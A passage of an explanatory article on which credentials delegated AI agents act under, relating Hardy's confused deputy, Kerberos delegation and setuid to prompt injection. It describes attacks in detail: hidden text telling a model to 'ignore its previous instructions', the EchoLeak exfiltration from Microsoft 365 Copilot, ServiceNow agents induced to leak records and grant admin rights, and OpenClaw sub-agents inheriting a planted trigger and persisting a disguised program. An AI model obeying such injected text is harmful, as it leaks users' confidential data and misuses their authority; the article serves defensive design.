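# Whose credentials a delegated AI agent acts under: the caller's, its own, or both

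## The parties to a delegated action, and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. Agents also pass work to one another. An office-assistant agent may pass a question about an invoice to the accounts department's agent, which may pass part of it to a third. To use the restricted files, databases and services at the end of this chain, an agent needs a *credential*, which is anything a program can present to obtain access, such as a login session, a secret key or an access token. An access token is a string that one server issues and others accept as evidence of a permission.

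A delegated agent can use the credentials of whoever gave it the task, its own credentials, or both. This choice determines what the agent can access, and therefore what an attacker who misleads it can access. It also determines whose name appears in the log.

Products have no common vocabulary for these arrangements, so this section uses descriptive terms. The *caller* is the user or agent that hands over a task at a given step, and the *target agent* receives the task and carries it out. The *originating user* is the person whose request started the chain, who may be several steps before the caller. A *resource* is a file, database, service or tool that the target agent acts on, and the *effective permissions* are the actions that a resource will accept from the target agent during one delegated task.

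### One delegated call, in order

Suppose a clerk wants to know what a supplier has charged for.

1. The clerk, as originating user, asks her assistant to summarise the invoice.
2. The assistant's model works out that the finance agent should do this, and the assistant, now the caller, sends that agent a message in plain language.
3. The finance agent's model has a list of tools with a description of each. It produces a structured call: the name of a tool and its arguments, here perhaps "read invoice" and a number.
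4. The software around the model sends the call to the invoice database and attaches a credential.
5. The database checks the credential and accepts or refuses the request.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, arranges the same chain as a hierarchy of parties whose authority counts: the human user, the operator, the first agent, its sub-agents, and the tool at the end. The operator is the organisation that configures the agent, chooses its models and tools, sets its policies and supplies its credentials. It takes no step in the sequence above, but its earlier decisions usually determine which credential the software has available at step 4.

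The database receives only an operation, some arguments and a credential. It doesn't receive the clerk's request, the assistant's message or anything the two models read in between, unless somebody has built a way to pass that context on, such as a token that names both the user and the agent. Some context can be lost earlier, if the first agent condenses the user's request and gives the next agent only a partial description. A request can therefore have a valid credential but no remaining connection to what the user asked for.

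Step 5 involves two separate checks. *Authentication* establishes who or what is making the request. *Authorization* establishes whether that party may perform this operation on this object. A payroll database can authenticate the finance agent and still refuse its request. People are tempted to read a valid token as proof that a request is proper, when it proves only that a known program sent the request. This mistake does more damage in practice than the reverse.

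Programs have long had their own identities for such checks. A *service account* is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. A nightly backup job, for example, logs in under its own name with permissions an administrator has granted it. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent with a service account differs from such a job. The backup job runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, whereas an agent turns a goal into calls while it runs, uses what the tools return in its later choices, and may start further agents. An administrator can read the backup job's code to learn how it will use its permissions, but an agent's permissions set only an upper limit, and what the agent does within that limit depends partly on whatever text it comes across.

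### What "the target's own configuration" contains

Documentation and engineers alike may describe a target agent as running "under its own configuration". The phrase covers at least five things:

- an identity, which is the name under which the agent authenticates;
- access tokens and keys, which resources accept or refuse;
- a tool list, which limits the calls the model can produce;
- a policy, meaning rules that software enforces outside the model, such as a person's approval for large payments;
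- a key for the model provider, which determines whose account pays for the language model.

Surapani and colleagues propose a longer record, in which an organisation also registers an agent's owner, its memory stores, the sources it retrieves text from and its right to create sub-agents.

A system need not take all of these from the same party. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which analyses agents as if they were operating systems, describes credentials stored in configuration files and environment variables (settings that a running program passes to the programs it starts), where every sub-agent and tool process inherits them. A sub-agent described as having "its own configuration" may therefore have its own instructions and a short tool list but still hold every credential its parent holds. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a test system on the same pattern to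 represent common practice. Its first agent receives one broad credential and passes it unchanged to sub-agents and tools. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agent permissions, so their choice of what counts as common practice should be treated with some caution.

The provider key causes a different misunderstanding. When a system takes this key from the caller, that determines who pays for the model's computation, but the key doesn't grant access to data such as invoices or payroll files.

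A tool list restricts an agent only to the extent that the tools are narrow. An agent whose single tool runs arbitrary commands can try anything its credentials permit. So the most important part of the configuration here is whose credentials reach the resource, the caller's or the target's.

### Hardy's compiler

Programs that hold permissions from two parties caused trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988, *Operating Systems Review*) tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

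Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, which was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in SYSX, its home directory.

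The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's license and allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

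Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmer wrote the code, and some users might be entitled to write there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to change the compiler each time another one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct at first and became wrong when the engineers added the license. To notice this, they would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

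He attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The user gave it the user's permissions by running it, and the license added permissions over SYSX. The compiler needed the license to write statistics and the user's permissions to write debugging output, but it could not indicate which source a given request relied on. The operating system allowed any request that either source permitted.

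Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one of its two authorities before opening a file. With the user's authority selected, the attempt to open (SYSX)BILL would fail, as it should. This worked here, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and the system also had permissions that didn't involve files. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

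Later retellings of the story change one detail. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 technical report by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, the compiler has access to the billing file because it records charges there. In Hardy's version, the compiler had no reason to use the billing file, and its license covered more than its job required. A narrower license, for (SYSX)STAT alone, would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy reminds anyone who attempts a solution that this file needs protection too. Limiting a program's permissions to what its job requires therefore limits the damage but does not remove the confusion.

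### Ambient authority and capabilities

The underlying condition is usually called *ambient* authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Files on Unix work this way. A program calls open() with a file name, which can come from anybody, and presents no credential. The call succeeds or fails according to the permissions of the account under which the program runs.

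Hardy proposed using a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and permits its use. In his design, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it only to write statistics. A user who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it, so they cannot supply one. The compiler therefore needs no rules for checking file names. Miller and colleagues note that file descriptors, the handles that Unix gives a program for files it has already opened, come close to being capabilities.

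Today, a caller might send an invoice number and leave the target agent to open the record with whatever token it holds. The caller could instead send a token that only permits reading that invoice. Surapani and colleagues regard this as the only approach that removes the confused deputy by construction, but they report that no framework in the work they reviewed applies it all the way from the user to the tool.

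Capabilities do not remove the problem altogether, however. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) defines freedom from such attacks for a small formal programming language and proves that capabilities stop only some of them. Capabilities stop the compiler attack, in which the attacker explicitly designates the object, but not attacks by implicit designation, in which the attacker's input influences what the deputy does with references it legitimately holds. The paper also identifies restrictions under which capabilities prevent every such attack, but these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. This limitation matters for agents because an instruction such as "now send the payroll file to this address" does not pass the agent a reference. If it succeeds, it does so by influencing an agent that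 already has the access needed to send the file.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document the agent has opened as one run of text. In *prompt injection*, the agent follows text in material such as a document as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score candidates' CVs. One candidate includes hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Security researchers call prompt injection *indirect* when the instruction arrives, as it does here, through a document whose author has no direct access to the system.

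David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into an ordinary field of a web page and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never interprets data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these measures make attacks harder rather than impossible. David C therefore suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

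A filter can't identify attacks just by looking for instructions in documents, because some of those instructions are legitimate. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use the term "indirect prompt injection" only when an agent follows instructions from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The same instruction, "delete file with ID 13", can be part of a clean-up the user wants or an act of sabotage.

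Hardy's user could not write to the billing file but could supply its name to the compiler, which could. Similarly, someone who sends an invoice cannot open the company's records but can include text that an agent will read. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without telling it that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the program that called it but cannot tell that text in a message prompted the request.

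The agent's case is worse for two reasons. The Tymshare attacker had an account and ran the compiler himself, but an invoice's author can attack an agent without doing either. The compiler was also fixed code, so a programmer could find the line that wrote the debugging output and make it use the caller's authority. An agent's actions are chosen by a model whose behaviour varies with its input, so there is no such line to correct.

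The term "confused deputy" has also taken on a broader meaning in this field. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to an agent that acts on an unauthorised request because it treats anything from the upstream agent as sanctioned. The paper adds that developers do not generally train models to question the authority of the party that prompts them. In this usage, the requester lacks permission for the action, as in Hardy's story. Dantuluri and Sundi use the term for an agent with legitimate authority that injected text redirects toward an attacker's goal. In that case the user and the caller may both be entitled to the action, and the attacker is a third party outside the chain of delegation. Checking the caller's permissions defends against a caller who lacks them, but it helps against the third party only to the extent that the caller's permissions are narrow.

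If injection will sometimes succeed, designers must decide how much authority an agent holds when it does. David C advises developers to rely on fixed, non-model safeguards that constrain what the system can do. He cites a strict rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Under that rule, an agent reading a supplier's invoice could do no more than the supplier could. The arrangements in ordinary use instead take their permissions from the caller or the target agent, not from the document's author.

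### Three modes and a worked example

In *caller mode*, the target agent acts with the caller's credentials. In *target mode*, it acts with credentials configured for the target agent itself. In *combined mode*, both parties' permissions count, and an action requires permission from either party (union) or from both (intersection). Hardy's compiler ran in combined mode as a union, until the hat switch let it choose which party's permissions to use for each file.

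In a small example for comparing the modes, a clerk's assistant is the caller and a finance agent is the target. Their standing permissions overlap in one place.

| Action | Clerk's assistant (caller) | Finance agent (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Read support tickets | Yes | No |
| Send external mail | Yes | No |
| Read payroll | No | Yes |
| Issue payments | No | Yes |

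The assistant gives the finance agent two legitimate tasks. One is to summarise an invoice, which requires reading it. The other is to pay an invoice that a manager has approved, which requires reading it and issuing a payment.

The supplier's invoice also contains a hostile instruction, in small white type that a person would overlook. It tells any agent that reads the page to collect confidential data and mail it to an outside address. Payroll records are confidential, and so are the support tickets, which contain customers' personal details. The attack can succeed only if the agent has permission to read at least one of these and to send external mail during the same task.

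We assume that the finance agent has working tools for all five actions, so the outcome depends only on credentials. We also assume that its model follows the hidden instruction whenever it reads the invoice. Real models often will not, but a comparison of credentials has to start from the case where the model has already failed.

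## Acting under the caller's credentials

In caller mode, the finance agent reads the invoice with the permissions of the clerk's assistant, and the invoice database treats the request as if the assistant had sent it. The three main ways to set this up are to start the target agent as a child of the caller's process, pass it a token from the caller, and run it in a session the user has already opened.

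### A child process

Coding agents and personal assistants often give part of a job to a *sub-agent*, an agent that they start for the purpose. It usually runs on the same computer and gets its credentials as follows:

1. A user starts the parent agent. The operating system runs it under that user's account, with keys for outside services in its environment variables.
2. The parent's model decides to delegate, and the software around the model starts a child process with a new instruction.
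3. The operating system runs the child under the same account and gives it a copy of the parent's environment variables.
4. The child opens a file or calls a service. The operating system checks the account and the service checks the key, and neither check distinguishes the child from the parent.

*Quine* (2026), a system that runs every agent as an ordinary Unix process, uses this mechanism deliberately. Each child receives its own task and inherits the parent's environment variables and context history. The context history is the text that the parent's model has worked from so far, and it may include hostile text. In the experiments in *Ring-0 by Default*, sub-agents in widely used coding agents also inherited their parents' permissions.

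Some frameworks pass on only part of the parent's authority. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and found that a child of its "build" agent can edit ordinary files and run shell commands but cannot change the to-do list or, by default, start children of its own. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenCode's children inherit only the parent's deny rules and get their other permissions from their own definitions. OpenCode therefore uses caller mode only in part, and a child may have a permission that its parent lacks but is not explicitly denied.

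In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, a sub-agent takes a snapshot of the tool rules that apply to whoever requested it, as OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains. OpenClaw also adds a shared set of "auth profiles", which are logins to the model provider, to the sub-agent's own as a fallback, and no setting turns this off. The sub-agent's access to files depends instead on its tools and the account they run under.

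### A forwarded token

When the agents run on different computers, the caller can send its credential over the network. The clerk logs in, and an authorization server issues an access token to her assistant. The assistant sends this token to the finance agent along with the task. The finance agent's software attaches the token to its call to the invoice database, which checks that the token is genuine, current and valid for the operation.

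Most such tokens are *bearer* tokens, which a resource accepts from anyone who presents them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a formal model of how authority moves between programs, describes this rule as "possession implies usability", meaning that whoever holds a token may use every privilege it grants.

Kolhe (2026) points out in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* that a caller can't restrict an ordinary token issued under OAuth, the most common standard for access tokens, without going back to the authorization server. A caller that skips this step sends the token with all its permissions. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but this limitation of OAuth is well known. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, forbids its servers to pass the tokens they receive to other services.

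### An open session

An agent built into a product may not need to handle a token. When the user logs in, the product's server records who she is and treats later requests in that session as hers. When she asks the agent for something, the server looks up her permissions for each request the agent makes. If that agent calls a second agent in the same product, the second one can also run under her permissions. According to the security company AppOmni, Now Assist, the set of AI agents in ServiceNow's business software, works this way unless an administrator configures it differently.

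A target agent that never sees the credential cannot copy it elsewhere, but during the session it can still use anything in the product that the user can, as far as its tools allow.

### The Kerberos precedent

Administrators of Windows networks encountered the problem of forwarded credentials in Kerberos, a login protocol. A central server, the key distribution centre (KDC), issues tickets that confirm users' identities. A user who logs in receives a *ticket-granting ticket*, which proves her identity to the KDC. She uses it to request a separate *service ticket* for each service she uses.

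Suppose that she opens a page on a web server, and the web server needs data from a database on her behalf. In the older arrangement, called unconstrained delegation, she gives the web server a ticket-granting ticket of her own. Microsoft's *1.3.3 Protocol Overview* sets out the exchange, which in outline runs as follows:

1. The user's computer obtains a ticket-granting ticket that is suitable for forwarding.
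2. It contacts the web server and sends a service ticket for that server, the forwarded ticket-granting ticket and the key needed to use it.
3. The web server presents the forwarded ticket to the KDC and requests a ticket for the database in the user's name.
4. The KDC returns a ticket that identifies the client as the user, not as the web server.
5. The web server presents this ticket, and the database responds as if the user had asked.

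Nothing limits step 3 to the database. The web server could also request a ticket for the mail or payroll system, and the KDC would issue it. An attacker who took over the web server could therefore impersonate its users to every other service on the network, even users who had only wanted one page.

Microsoft introduced *constrained delegation* with Windows Server 2003, according to Compass Security (2025). The web server shows the KDC the service ticket that the user presented and requests a ticket for the database in her name, so the user's computer no longer sends a ticket-granting ticket. A policy lists the services to which this web server may delegate, and the KDC refuses requests for any others. An attacker who takes over the web server can still reach the database as the user, but not mail or payroll.

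Windows Server 2012 added a version in which the database's administrator decides which web servers may act for users there. Microsoft explains that, until then, the people who ran a service could not tell which other servers could delegate to it.

Constrained delegation restricted which services the web server could access as the user, but at the database the server still acts with all of her permissions. The change also removed her from the decision, because under Microsoft's specification her computer does not request the delegation and cannot detect it. A companion extension lets a server obtain the starting ticket for a user who logged in by a method other than Kerberos. The KDC then relies on the server's assertion that she logged in. Windows can mark such identities so that a resource can treat them differently.

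Agent designers have the same options. If the assistant forwards a token that works at every company service, the finance agent can use it at any of them, like the web server under unconstrained delegation. If the token works only at the invoice database, the finance agent can't use it to reach the ticket system or the mail server, but it can still read every invoice that the assistant can.

### What caller mode guarantees

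During the task, the target agent cannot perform any action that the caller could not perform. If P(caller) is the set of actions that resources permit the caller, then:

effective permissions ⊆ P(caller)

When the caller passes on its credentials in full, the two sets are equal.

The guarantee holds only if resources check the caller's credential on every request and the target agent uses no other credential. An agent that tries the caller's token first and falls back on its own service account after a refusal is running in combined mode, with the union of both credentials' permissions.

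Under these conditions, caller mode prevents the classic confused deputy problem, in which the requester lacks a permission that the agent has. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everybody's salary, and the agent has that access for administrative work. In caller mode, the database receives the employee's credential and rejects the request, whether or not the model detects a problem.

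The guarantee applies to the immediate caller, who may not be the user who made the original request. Suppose the clerk's assistant runs under a service account that can open files the clerk cannot. A target agent that acts with the assistant's credentials can open those files too, and the clerk may see their contents in the reply. The guarantee extends to the clerk only if every agent in the chain acts with her credentials, so that no step adds permissions.

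### More access than the task needs

In caller mode, the agent receives all of the caller's permissions, regardless of what the task requires. Summarising an invoice requires reading only one record, but an agent doing this for an administrator receives all of the administrator's permissions.

This excess matters most when an attacker gains control of the target agent or one of its tools. Dantuluri and Sundi list both a compromised sub-agent with over-broad authority and the theft of a bearer credential as threats. An attacker who copies a forwarded token out of the target agent can use it from a different computer, even after the agent is shut down, until the token expires or the authorization server revokes it.

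Cancelling the task may not end the agent's access either. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker agent that still holds a live token after the user has cancelled the job. OpenClaw has a related problem with its snapshots of tool rules. If an administrator changes the requester's rules while a child agent is running, the child can keep the old ones, although current global restrictions still apply to it.

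Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, state the missing limit as a formal requirement. In their model, each sub-agent b has a role, written ρ(b), such as retrieval or monitoring. Each role has a set of authorised resources, written τ(ρ(b)). They require that:

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

A child agent may therefore use only what its role allows, even if its parent holds more permissions. Caller mode instead limits the child to its parent's permissions, so a system can keep the caller-mode guarantee and still let a child exceed its role. Cai and colleagues propose a registry that would enforce both limits. When a parent starts a child, it would register the child's role and resources, and it could not grant anything it does not hold. Software outside the model would check every tool call against the registry.

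The researchers tested OpenClaw in an isolated container, mostly with its default settings but with command-line access switched on. OpenClaw gave sub-agents every tool except those for managing sessions. To test resource access, the researchers started a sub-agent with a prompt unrelated to running commands, then told it to run a disguised program and register that program to start at login. The sub-agent did both, and the program ran again after a reboot.

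In another test, the researchers told the main agent to read out a particular file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", then started a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. They never mentioned the file to the sub-agent, but it had inherited the instruction and read out the file when they sent it the word. An instruction planted in a parent's context can therefore direct its children, which also hold the parent's tools. Cai and colleagues argue that deleting the instruction from the parent would not delete it from children already running.

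The researchers repeated the attacks with models from five more vendors: MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. All five models reproduced the main behaviours, and the researchers concluded that the weakness lies in the framework. They then examined two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, which start sub-agents from a prompt written for the role instead of a copy of the parent's whole context. These sub-agents receive less of the parent's context, but neither framework restricts resources by role. Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands.

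These tests show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed, because the paper gives no number of attempts or success rates. In the resource-access test, the researchers gave the hostile commands directly to the sub-agent, and the commands used command-line access that the researchers had switched on. The researchers explain how their registry would block each step but report no test of it. The results don't contradict the caller-mode guarantee, since the sub-agents exceeded their roles without exceeding what their parent could do.

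### The invoice example in caller mode

The finance agent now acts with the permissions of the clerk's assistant, and its own permissions have no effect.

| Attempted action | Reason for the attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Both legitimate tasks | Accepted |
| Issue a payment | Paying the approved invoice | Refused |
| Read payroll | Hidden instruction | Refused |
| Read support tickets | Hidden instruction | Accepted |
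| Send external mail | Hidden instruction | Accepted |

The finance agent can summarise the invoice but cannot pay it, even though paying invoices is its job and a manager has approved the payment. The company could solve this by permitting the assistant to issue payments, but then the assistant and every other agent that acts with the assistant's credentials could also make payments.

The attacker can't access payroll but can still get the support tickets sent out by mail, and the mail server's log may name only the assistant. The finance agent's own account can neither read tickets nor send external mail, so both permissions needed for the leak come from the caller's credentials. The leak happens even though every resource correctly checks the credential it receives.

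The company could prevent this leak by withholding either permission from the forwarded credential. That is harder when the task itself requires external mail, such as sending a query to a supplier. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a limit on monitors that judge an action by its actor, purpose, operation, data category and destination, but do not examine the content or amount of data. If such a monitor permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also permit a secret message that matches it on those five attributes, because it cannot distinguish the two. Messages to such a destination therefore need a separate check on their content.

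The same researchers ran 45 scripted attacks against their own monitor to measure how much one destination can matter. With permissions limited to what each task required, none succeeded. When they added a single external address "for convenience", 30 succeeded. The scripts were simple and tested the monitor's logic rather than a live system, but the monitor was the same in both runs.

### When the caller has more rights than the author

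When a caller with many rights has an agent read text written by someone with fewer rights, the writer may be able to use the caller's permissions. This is again a confused deputy, but the excess authority comes from the caller. Researchers demonstrated this in two business products in 2025.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's documents and messages. Aim Labs, a security research group, found an attack on it that the group named EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an outsider sending an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email together with confidential material and follow the instructions. The employee's browser then sent the confidential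 material out in an automatic web request, without the employee clicking on anything.

The attack used the employee's rights. Copilot collected material from the employee's working environment, including their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, none of which the sender could open. Ravia compares the model to a *suid* program, which on Unix runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it. The comparison describes the sender's position well, since Copilot had access that the sender lacked. For the employee, Copilot was working in caller mode and using their own material.

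Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, records that the public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of a working attack on a widely used product, but not of data theft.

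The other product was ServiceNow's Now Assist, whose agents can find and call one another. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello of AppOmni had set up several agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and another could read, create and change records. He also created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's.

This user opened a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator's agent read the ticket, it got the record-keeping agent to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, Costello got an agent to grant a malicious user the administrator role, and he found that agents could email confidential records out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

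AppOmni says that Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not those of the person who wrote the malicious text. Under that default, both agents had the administrator's permissions, so the attack used the administrator's rights. The record-keeping agent was more powerful because of its tools. Limiting the ticket-reading agent to a few tools gave little protection while it could call an agent with more. Kolhe instead describes low-privileged agents enlisting "higher-privileged peers", and AppOmni itself writes of "more powerful agents".

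ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but ServiceNow's reply supports AppOmni's account of how the agents behave. AppOmni advises customers to have a person approve each action by tools that change records or send mail, and to put agents in separate teams so that an agent that reads tickets can't call one that edits records.

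Under both measures, every call still runs with the administrator's permissions. If a user with an ordinary account ran the ticket-reading agent instead, the attacker could reach only what that account could reach. According to the AI Agent Index, ServiceNow also lets administrators set which data an agent may access separately from who may invoke it, so an agent's access need not depend entirely on its caller.

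## Acting under the target agent's own credentials

In target mode, the finance agent opens the invoice with an account of its own. The database checks what that account may do and ignores the permissions of the clerk and her assistant. If P(target) is the set of actions that resources permit the target agent, then:

effective permissions ⊆ P(target)

This limit is the same for every caller. An intern's assistant and the finance director's assistant get the same access through the finance agent, unless its software distinguishes between them before it acts.

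### Setuid programs

Unix has used this arrangement since the 1970s for jobs that require more rights than the user has. It stores users' passwords, in scrambled form, in a file that only the administrator's account, called root, can change. Ordinary users change their own passwords with a program called passwd, which belongs to root and has a marker called the *setuid* ("set user ID") bit.

1. A user starts passwd from her own account.
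2. Because of the setuid bit, the operating system runs the program with root's permissions. The running program has an *effective user ID*, here root's, which determines its access to files, and a *real user ID*, which is still hers.
3. The program looks up the real user ID and stops if she has named somebody else's account.
4. It asks for her current password and checks it.
5. It writes the new password to the file. The operating system allows this because the effective user is root.

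The user can perform only one operation on one entry, and the program's code defines that operation. She never gains write access to the file. Without steps 3 and 4, any user could change anyone's password, because at step 5 the operating system considers only root's permissions.

A user can also influence a setuid program through the environment variables it inherits, one of which can name extra code to load at startup. Linux restricts this variable for setuid programs because a user could otherwise run her own code as root. Any text an agent's model reads can influence the agent in a similar way.

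### Service accounts and makers' connections

To have an agent act under its own credentials, the operator usually gives it a service account and stores the account's key on the agent's server. The software around the model then attaches this key to every call, no matter who requested the task.

Other agents run on the account of the person who built them. This is an option in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no programming, where the builder is called the *maker*. When a tool has to log in to another service, it can use end-user credentials, which means the agent asks each user to sign in and the tool runs under that user's identity (caller mode). It can instead use maker-provided credentials, which means it uses the maker's connection for every user.

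Microsoft recommends the maker's credentials for low-risk uses, such as getting a weather forecast or looking up a support team's phone number by postal code. It recommends the user's credentials when only particular people may access the data, or when the agent works on a user's behalf.

Makers also use their own credentials to give people data they could not otherwise access. Pentyala (2025) describes users who need to view or submit records in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, but have no permissions there. Duffy (2026) wrote on Microsoft's support forum that he wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow through his read-only access, and that maker-provided credentials made this possible.

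A maker's account is riskier than a service account because its permissions cover the maker's whole job. Microsoft (2026) warns that every user of an agent that runs under its maker's account inherits the maker's permissions. A maker may use their own account for convenience during testing and then publish the agent without changing this. The agent may also keep running after its maker has left the company, with nobody responsible for reviewing its access.

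Microsoft's descriptions of the default are not entirely consistent. The same article states that tools use end-user credentials by default, but also that certain tools default to the maker's credentials. Microsoft's administrator documentation states only that both options are available unless somebody disables one. A maker therefore has to check each tool.

Administrators can block maker-provided credentials. According to a Microsoft notice republished by itelio, the general release date is 25 August 2026 and the block is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, every tool of every agent in the affected environment immediately requires the user's own sign-in.

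### Reasons to use target mode

Target mode lets an organisation offer callers a narrow operation without granting them the broader permission that the operation requires. The clerk's assistant can ask the finance agent to pay an invoice that a manager has approved, without holding the general permission to issue payments that it would need in caller mode.

Secrets can also stay with the target agent. The assistant never receives the key to the payment service, so an attacker who takes over the assistant can send requests to the finance agent but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. This benefit depends on where the operator keeps the key. Microsoft reports that a common mistake is pasting keys or tokens directly into an agent's logic, where anyone who can view the agent's definition may be able to read them. It recommends keeping secrets in a separate store and having the software fetch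 a key when it needs one.

Scheduled and event-triggered work is the hardest to run under any credentials but the agent's own, because an agent that starts at midnight, or whenever an email arrives, has no user available to sign in. reshmee's *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* therefore treats maker-provided credentials as a requirement for such agents and compares them to a service account. Microsoft confirms that scheduled and autonomous agents fail when an administrator blocks these credentials. A user could leave a long-lived token with an agent instead, but the agent would then hold her access while she was away.

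### The formal condition for a confused deputy

The danger is that callers may obtain things through the agent that they have no right to. Siu and colleagues express this with a set R of permissions, in which the pair (x, y) means that x may access y. Let u be an authenticated user, a the agent and r a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses r at the user's request and:

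(u, r) ∉ R and (a, r) ∈ R

In target mode, an agent can use its own access on behalf of a user who lacks it. For example, if an employee who isn't allowed to see other people's salaries asks the agent for everybody's salary, the personnel database receives the agent's credential and returns the salaries.

The condition, read literally, also covers passwd. The user cannot write to the password file, but the program can, and it does so at her request, as the administrator intended. The problem is that R records access to whole resources, not to particular operations. Siu and colleagues hold that the agent should act with the user's permissions, which would prevent the attack but also stop passwd from working.

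A second set, E, can separate the two cases. It would contain the pairs of caller and operation that the organisation has decided to allow, such as a user and "change my own password". An agent would then be a confused deputy only when it performed an operation that the caller had no permission for under either R or E.

Siu and colleagues classify the salary request as a failure of *source authorization*, but their formal test for it considers only whether an instruction came from an authenticated source. The employee has logged in, so the request passes. Their rule of *data isolation*, which allows data to move only between parties with permission to exchange it, would catch the reply containing the salaries, but not necessarily an unauthorised payment, which can happen without the requester receiving any confidential data.

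### The invoice example in target mode

The finance agent now acts with its own permissions, and those of the clerk's assistant have no effect on its calls.

| Attempted action | Reason for the attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Both legitimate tasks | Accepted |
| Issue a payment | Paying the approved invoice | Accepted |
| Read payroll | Hidden instruction | Accepted |
| Read support tickets | Hidden instruction | Refused |
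| Send external mail | Hidden instruction | Refused |

Both legitimate tasks succeed. The hidden instruction can no longer reach the support tickets, but it can reach payroll. The finance agent cannot mail the records to the attacker, so at first the attack appears to fail.

However, the finance agent still has to reply to the clerk's assistant, which has permission to send external mail. The reply can contain the payroll records and the instruction to mail them. If the assistant's model also follows the instruction, the records leave the company, even though neither agent's account could both read payroll and send external mail. If the assistant ignores the instruction, the clerk may still see records she isn't allowed to read.

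The company could restrict what the finance agent sends back. After a payment, its software could return only an invoice number, an amount and a date, in fixed fields with no space for payroll records or instructions. This would work less well for the summary, because the clerk wants to know what the supplier charged for, which requires free text.

A different hidden instruction could do damage without the assistant's help. If the invoice contained an instruction to pay a second, false invoice, the payment service would accept the agent's request, though it would have refused it in caller mode. The clerk's assistant could also request payroll records without any hidden text, since nothing described so far restricts what it may ask for.

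### The entry check

An *entry check* is code in the target agent that determines whether this caller may request this operation. It does the job of steps 3 and 4 in passwd. For a payment, it could work like this:

1. The finance agent's software authenticates the caller from a credential, not from a name in the message.
2. It looks up the operations that this caller may request. The clerk's assistant may request a summary or the payment of an approved invoice, but not payroll records.
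3. It finds the invoice in the accounts system and confirms that a manager has approved it and that the payee and amount match.
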